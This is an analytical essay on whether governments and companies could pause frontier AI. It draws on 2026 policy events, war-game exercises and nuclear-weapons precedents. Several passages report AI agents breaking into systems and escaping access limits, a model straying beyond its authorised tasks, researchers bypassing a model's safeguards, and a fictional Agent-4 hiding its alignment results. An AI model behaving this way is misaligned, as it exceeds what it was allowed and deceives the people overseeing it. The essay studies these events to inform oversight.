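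President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the safeguards, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. This gives directors better information than the fictional committee had, because an outside evaluator can tell them what is wrong without relying on the company's managers. But the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026), which leaves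 the final decision with companies that may lose customers if they stop.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force has few known powers, despite its name. Trump had not said what powers it would have when he announced it on 4 October, according to The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter asks it to review the risks and how the government learns of incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing authorities. It has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

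The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the Force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. All four are administration officials who answer to the President and his chief of staff. Trump also assigned them to keep America ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so a researcher who brought him a memo about Agent-4 would have to change his mind. The President could also ignore any advice from the Force to pause.

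The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil cases. Prosecutors can punish a company whose agents break into computers, but they can do little about a misaligned system that has done nothing illegal. In June, Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government may learn something alarming in that time, but a request for access doesn't give it the power to block the release. Such access also comes too late for a system like Agent-4, which begins its most dangerous work long before any release.

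A President who wanted to force a halt could try other laws. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act seems to let the government take over so much compute that private companies could no longer train frontier models. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. An American company could comply by leaving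 Europe while its own researchers kept using the model. OpenBrain never sells Agent-4, so a European order to withdraw it would have no effect.

Some proposals would go further. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model, and for a law against training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. He also proposes waiting periods before a company uses a new model for research. UA.News notes that OpenAI, replying hours later, favoured limits that rise as safety improves but didn't explain the government's role or what happens to a company that breaks them. An earlier OpenAI proposal had a similar gap. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found it far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement, thresholds and the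 institutions that would assess models, most of which do not exist yet. Without those institutions, a regulator could have the legal power to stop a model but nobody qualified to advise it on when to use that power.

### Captured, slow or too powerful

Regulators often come to serve the industry they supervise, which economists call capture. It's a particular danger here because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. Critics gained another argument in October, when somebody leaked a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public and the public distrusts the industry. This is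 a fair answer about the passage of a law, but it's less reassuring about what happens afterward, when the newspapers have lost interest and the same few specialists move between the evaluators and the companies.

Some rules make capture harder. If a company picks its own evaluator, evaluators who want more work have a reason to be lenient. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal to rate evaluators, assign them to companies and bar them from financial ties to the developers they examine. A developer's proposal can still be a good one, but Congress would do well to have someone else write the details.

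The objection that committees are slow is stronger here than in most settings. OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary progress in a week, so if the system keeps running while a careful board deliberates, the decision may no longer matter by the time the board finishes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the emergency halt, which one engineer can start, from the decision to resume, which can take as long as it needs. Delay then slows the project but doesn't let the danger grow. The rival may still be catching up, though, and a board that blocked every step for months would face enormous pressure to approve something. A longer lead therefore gives the board more time to deliberate.

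The last objection is that a body strong enough to stop the most powerful technology in the world might keep that power for itself. The slowdown ending includes safeguards against this. After the merger, a committee of five to ten executives and a similar number of officials, including the President, must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Orders approved by the full committee outrank those of any single leader. Each member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest but doesn't stop them from acting together against everyone else.

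Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board a narrower role. It could forbid training or use on grounds of technical safety, but other officials would decide what to do with the AI and how to negotiate with China. A group that can only block decisions has much less to gain from keeping its power than one that can direct a superintelligence. She admits that the two kinds of decision overlap, because fear of a rival can change how much risk a member will accept. Members could also demand favours in return for lifting a veto. Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would limit this, although each gives supporters of a dangerous system another chance to get it switched back on.

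## How officials decide: exercises and nuclear precedents

A board can have full authority to stop a project but never seriously consider doing so. Hardly any officials have faced a choice like the committee's in *AI 2027*, so it is hard to know whether they would seriously consider stopping. Most of the evidence comes from exercises, in which the players risk nothing, and from high-stakes decisions about nuclear weapons, a very different technology.

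### RAND's exercises

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI". In each two-hour session, ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a security crisis. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator leads their discussion of what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again after a second briefing. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

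The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the decision in *AI 2027*. Players learn that China's leaders plan to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI itself and asks the government for direct support. In an *Infinite Potential* report on six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

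So the players didn't treat racing as the only choice. But the company had asked for help, and the players often proposed some, such as investment, looser energy rules and access to government data. They couldn't quickly check whether the company's claims were true, or whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who believed in such an advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

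A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins after control of AI has failed. A cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials.

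In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted the government could. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran them. They also wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. Some of their options were incompatible. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if an AI was behind it, they needed China's help to lock down networks.

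None of the plans and capabilities that Smith and colleagues list involves halting AI development. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. This makes some sense in the scenario, since halting the training of new systems wouldn't stop agents that have already spread. The players' preference also suggests that a frightening incident could persuade officials to build more AI.

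### Games with more than one side

RAND's players all advise the same President, while those in Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, form rival teams. There are usually four teams, playing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each team decides how hard to compete and whether to cooperate, so a general halt would require the teams to agree to it.

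*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Teams often made international agreements but struggled to maintain them. The facilitators concluded that racing was destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But these conclusions come from structured questioning of three senior facilitators, and we can't tell from them how often teams chose to stop. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so its designers had reasons to make racing dangerous.

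In the AI Futures Project's sessions, about 25 of which informed *AI 2027*, one player acts as the AI and draws its goals from a range that includes good and bad ones. Other players act as governments, companies and the safety community. One participant described two sessions on an online forum. In the first, an unusually worried and competent American administration led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government while everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

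Two games prove very little, but they show how much can depend on the set-up. The organisers decided before play began which government would be worried about AI. The first session therefore suggests what a determined American administration might achieve, but not whether a real one would be determined.

Selection is also a problem in RAND's exercises. The team mostly invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts. Later sessions drew on more senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 such officials playing cabinet members.

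Even serving ministers don't face the real consequences of their decisions in a game, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A player can give up the lead over China without having to explain it to voters, but can also gamble on a dangerous system without being exposed to the harm it might cause. I would trust the exercises more on what officials would need than on how they would vote. When experienced people in every run say they couldn't shut down the right machines, someone should check whether that is true.

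### The bomb project after Germany's defeat

The United States built the atomic bomb because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 they had much less reason to fear this, because American investigators in Strasbourg had found papers in November showing that German physicists were far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project soon afterwards for this reason, but almost none of his colleagues did the same. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later said that its staff had never worked harder than in the weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

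Germany had never been the only possible target, however. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The Pacific war was continuing, so the project already had another purpose when its original one ended.

Harry Truman became President on 12 April 1945 and had his first full briefing on the atomic bomb on 25 April. By then the project had cost nearly $2 billion. James Byrnes, later Truman's Secretary of State, had warned Roosevelt in March that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. A President who cancelled it just before it succeeded could have expected at least as much investigation and criticism.

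In May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee, which discussed how to use the bomb, what to tell the Soviet Union and how to control atomic energy after the war. It hardly discussed whether to use the bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists who advised it, remembered the bomb's use as a foregone conclusion. The members considered a harmless demonstration mainly over lunch on 31 May. They worried that the bomb might fail to explode and that Japan might move prisoners of war to the site. The next day they recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. One member, Ralph Bard, later changed his mind and asked for a warning.

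Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory thought the question was still open. Seven of them, led by James Franck, finished a report on 11 June that proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. The Franck Report argued that America's monopoly would last only a few years. It said a surprise attack would make other countries less willing to trust the United States, and that without trust there would be no international control and an arms race would follow.

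Stimson's office passed the question to the four physicists, who replied on 16 June that they could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer, one of the four, admitted in 1954 that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. The Chicago scientists had received only a limited hearing, from colleagues who lacked the information they needed to answer.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the project, addressed a petition directly to President Truman. Dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and bearing 70 signatures, it asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was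 abroad, and Truman apparently never saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

Groves wrote in his 1962 memoir that Truman's decision was "one of noninterference", a decision "not to upset the existing plans". Truman insisted in his own memoirs that the decision had been his. They may both be right, because Truman had the authority to decide but the plan would go ahead unless he objected. Under the order of 25 July, the air force was to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready, without needing his approval again.

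On 10 August Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval, although the next one would have been ready in about a week. His order shows that he could still interrupt the plan at a very late stage. But Japan had offered to surrender that day, so he gave up much less by stopping than he would have in July.

Some of the pressures on Truman were real constraints. People were still dying in the war, so delay meant more deaths. The United States would have only two bombs ready in early August, and a demonstration would have used up one. But the $2 billion was already spent, and it mattered only because officials expected to have to justify it. Truman also took over from Roosevelt's advisers the assumption that the bomb would be used. That assumption ruled out no option in principle, but it made people unlikely to propose a different one. Stimson wrote in 1947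 that he had never heard a responsible official suggest that the United States shouldn't use the bomb in the war.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Within weeks, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb releases energy by fusing light atoms and could be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. This time the government considered whether to build the weapon before going ahead.

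The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight members attended the committee's meeting at the end of October, and all of them opposed a crash programme.

Their reasons were partly practical. Nobody had a working design, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. The weapon might need a lot of tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The United States already had well over a hundred atomic bombs to deter an attack. They also objected morally, because a bomb of almost unlimited power would be useful mainly for killing civilians.

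Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise never to build the hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join such a pledge. They pointed out that a country developing the bomb would have to test it, and that others could detect the test from far away, so the pledge wouldn't need inspectors inside the Soviet Union. The committee proposed a narrow halt, since it also recommended more work on atomic bombs.

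The commissioners split three to two against the crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, arguing that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States didn't, and that American restraint wouldn't stop Stalin. Several influential members of Congress agreed with them. The debate was supposed to be secret, but a senator mentioned the weapon on television in November 1949 and the newspapers took up the story. The leak probably helped supporters of the crash programme, because Truman now had to worry about telling the public that he had turned down a weapon the Soviet Union might build. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a leak helps the people who want to slow down.

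Truman sought advice on the hydrogen bomb from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal had serious doubts but signed their recommendation. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he replied that the United States therefore had no choice. Lilienthal wrote in his journal that objecting had been like saying no to a steamroller.

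The recommendation was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and to leave mass production for later. Truman's public statement told the commission to "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including this one. In March, less than six weeks later, and after Britain had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman turned this modest first step into a crash programme.

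The scientists were right about the design. Calculations in 1950 showed that the version Teller favoured would probably fail, and he and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in early 1951. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and one comparable to the American design in November 1955.

Historians and participants still disagree about whether Truman missed a real chance to stop the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would have been safe because, even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, the United States could have caught up quickly and its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. By 1952 the United States had tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as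 powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was much more pessimistic. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) supports Sakharov's main point, that Stalin was unlikely to hold back. Soviet physicists were already working on the weapon before Truman's decision.

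York and Sakharov could both be right. Sakharov's evidence suggests that the Soviet Union wouldn't have stopped, while York argues that the United States could have waited anyway. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, but the answer wouldn't settle either point. To judge how dangerous a delay would be, he also needed to know how soon they could build one and what they could do with it against a country that already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

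A later opportunity came in 1952, when a State Department panel led by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test one. McGeorge Bundy, who helped draft the panel's report and later became national security adviser, thought the government had been wrong not to explore such an agreement. The test went ahead three days before a presidential election. Nobody had asked the Soviet Union to agree, so the belief that it would refuse remained an assumption, though probably a correct one.

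The Soviet bomb constrained Truman, since he could no longer prevent an arms race alone. Soviet fusion research also constrained him, although Americans knew little about it at the time. But the claim that he had "no choice" was an overstatement, because his own advisers had described an alternative in detail and explained how to check whether the Soviets were complying.

### A project that Congress did cancel

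Governments sometimes cancel large projects after work has begun. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 20 kilometres of the tunnel. The Manhattan Project had also cost about $2 billion, though a dollar bought about eight times as much in 1945 as in 1993.

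The collider's estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion. Foreign governments had contributed much less than its supporters had hoped, and a Congress with many new members wanted to reduce the deficit. The House of Representatives had voted against the project in June 1993, a day after it saved the space station by a single vote. The Senate tried to keep the project going, and President Clinton supported it but didn't fight very hard for it. In October the House rejected it again by about two to one. Congress then set aside $640 million to close it down.

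So the money already spent didn't force anyone to continue. Members could compare the remaining cost with the remaining benefit, as economists recommend, and many decided the collider wasn't worth finishing. But stopping was much easier than it would have been for Truman. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and nobody thought the United States would be in danger without the collider. European physicists were planning a rival machine, which found the Higgs boson in 2012, but the United States gave up prestige and jobs rather than security by losing that race.

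The collider also had a different default, because it needed new money from Congress every year and losing one vote could end it. An AI company that pays for its datacentres with revenue and private investment doesn't face an annual vote. Nor did any hospital or ministry rely on the half-built accelerator. The cancellation shows that a project can be stopped despite past spending and momentum when no military rival is involved, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when there is one.

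### "I don't know"

In a May 2025 interview for The New York Times, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance about a situation in which AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. Vance said he didn't know whether the government could pause AI. If the United States paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He also said he hoped the Pope would offer moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government wasn't equipped to provide.

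Vance was unsure what China would do. He didn't say that the government lacked the legal power to stop a company, or that an order would come too late. His answer is therefore evidence that officials may be unlikely to choose a pause, but not that a pause is impossible. It was also honest, and more open than Truman's, because Vance didn't claim to know that China would carry on.

By September 2026 the administration sounded much more certain. The heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slower pace, and President Trump called the idea "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and reports that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

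Neither Vance nor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to companies stopping on their own, but both opposed government action to bring about a pause. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," Vance told them, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. Sacks wrote that he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, and that it didn't need anyone's permission. But a company that stops alone has to worry about its competitors, which is why Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a coordinated slowdown. Both sides therefore have a reason to wait, since the companies can say that they need the government to act and the government can say that it can't because of China.

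Trump's remark about the lead is hard to reconcile with Vance's earlier fear. A country that is well ahead can pause without falling behind, provided the pause is shorter than its lead. In *AI 2027*, too, the President refuses China's offer of a pause because America is winning. If officials treat being behind as a reason to hurry and being ahead as a reason not to stop, then no position in the race would justify a pause, and the size of the lead isn't what constrains their decision.

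A President would still be reckless to ignore Chinese competition. How much it limits his options depends on how far behind China is, how long the pause would last, and whether China would use the time to catch up or agree to stop as well. Intelligence agencies can estimate how far behind China is, and the government can choose the length of the pause. Diplomats would have to talk to Beijing to explore how China would respond, preferably before a system like Agent-4 exists.

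## How a pause is started, kept up and ended

A President who wanted to pause AI would still have to say what should stop. In 2026 companies described very different actions as pauses, from a two-week break in one kind of training to a halt on almost all work with their best models. The US government also cut off customers' access to a leading model for 18 days. A company that has paused may therefore still be doing its most dangerous work.

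### What an order to pause has to specify

A usable pause order has five parts: a trigger, a scope, a length, a condition for restarting, and an enforcer who can check that work has stopped. The scope matters most, because halting training, internal use and release have different effects. In *AI 2027*, the researchers who want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4 specify the scope, but the story includes no length for the pause and no test that Agent-4 could pass to return to use.

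Alaga and Schuett proposed a fuller scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer halts certain research, and other developers hear of the result and halt related work. They all resume only after somebody has analysed the danger and the safeguards meet a set threshold. Public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or the law could enforce the scheme. A company that reports a danger doesn't fall behind its competitors, because they stop too. The companies that halted work in 2026 did so separately.

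### The halts of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and Axios reported the company's announcement on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. About two weeks later, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described the run as reportedly on hold. OpenAI is the better source for its own schedule, but the discrepancy shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a training pause is in force.

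On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November, mentions this pause in the past tense and says it came at a "real competitive cost". It doesn't say when or how the pause ended, or what the new safeguards had to achieve, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its condition.

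Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced at the end of August that the company had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, this time before pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

| Halt | What stopped | What came before it | Length | Condition for restarting |
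|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, June | Foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic then cut off all customers | A report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | 18 days | None at first; later, security commitments |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | New safeguards |
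| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks | Not specified in detail |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | End date unclear | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Tests in which the model strayed beyond its authorised tasks | October date dropped | Unclear |
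| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic, trial rule | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | The end of that model's training | 14 days | The 14 days pass |

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, applied only to the model's release. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research, in which case the public learns less about what the company has.

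Much of Anthropic's work continues during its November delay, including smaller research projects that Amodei acknowledges, according to UA.News, will make up for part of the lost time. The company is also using the time for safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 employees to it, on top of dozens it had already moved. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But only three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

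IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* also reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued. The limit on internal use most resembles what the researchers in *AI 2027* ask for, and it got the least attention.

### The halt that a government ordered

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so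 it switched off both models for all customers.

The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans' access. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the letter gave no technical details to counter it.

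Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department relied on export law, using an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation is a poor match for an order covering all foreigners.

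It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, but a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review describes the order's legal basis as novel and uncertain, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, which the government withdrew a week later.

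The order was also issued without the usual discussion between departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company committed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Some outlets attributed the reversal to fears that foreign competitors would gain ground,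 but the government hasn't confirmed this.

This is the closest real case to the decision in *AI 2027*, and it shows that the government can get a company to switch off a model within hours on disputed evidence. However, the power was narrower than it looked, because the order covered only access, not training. A similar letter about Agent-4 could probably keep foreign employees away from the weights, since handing over weights looks much more like an export than answering a question does. OpenBrain's American staff could keep working, perhaps without some of the researchers who were checking the system.

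R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that software has none. Fable 5 had one, because it ran on servers where Anthropic could cut off access. The argument applies much better to a model that anyone can download.

Italy caused an earlier suspension in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after the data protection authority raised concerns about privacy and children. Neither government stopped any training, and no publicly known order has yet made a company stop training a frontier model.

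### Governments and the call for a slower pace

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for something less than a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

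President Trump rejected even this, promising in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His administration had shut off Fable 5 three months earlier, so it was evidently willing to stop a particular model. But that order was meant to keep an American model away from foreigners, which suits a country trying to preserve its lead, while a general slowdown would risk that lead.

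Beijing had its own reasons for suspicion, since Amodei had combined his call for coordination with one for tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington nonetheless announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither arrangement commits anyone to slow down. According to Reuters and Axios, the two sides describe the dialogue differently.

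The incident channel could still matter for a later pause. The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, what two competitors do depends on four quantities: the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Both sides may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the other side hurries to catch up.

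Amodei's plan assumes the last case and tries to address it by restricting chips. In the model, the side that is behind stops hurrying when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and a smaller supply of chips doesn't have this effect. Shared evidence about an incident might change that belief. But the model may not describe Chinese leaders well, since they would have to believe evidence from a competitor.

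### Waiting periods and a limit on intelligence

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would start at about 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News, the responsible agency could extend it considerably, and the law would allow narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a trial of the same idea. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

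A waiting period slows research without stopping it, because the company can still use its older models. At the speeds in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would make about twelve years of ordinary algorithmic progress in 90 days with Agent-4, and about six years without it.

The main benefit would come from the timing. If Agent-4 finished training in September 2027, a wait of 60 to 90 days would last until November or December. When the committee met in October, it would be deciding whether to let Agent-4 start working on more capable successors. The exception for safety research would be a weak point, though, because alignment research is where Agent-4 conceals its results.

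Someone would also have to check that a company had paused. From outside, a datacentre used to improve a model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, so the check depends on people inside. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the promise of embedded evaluators but reports that the companies aren't giving them full employee access, partly to protect intellectual property.

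OpenAI's essay, published the same day, proposes limits on how much more intelligent AI systems may be than people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI argues that even a system with the right goals could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

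It would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of an N-word text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten scores 10, and perfect prediction scores 1, so lower is better.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Using perplexity to compare AI with people is also difficult. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, though nobody would have called those models superintelligent.

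The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be. Business Standard notes that there is also no agreed method for deciding when a model can safely help train its successor. Amodei's regulator would need such a method to end a waiting period.

### Why pauses end, or never start

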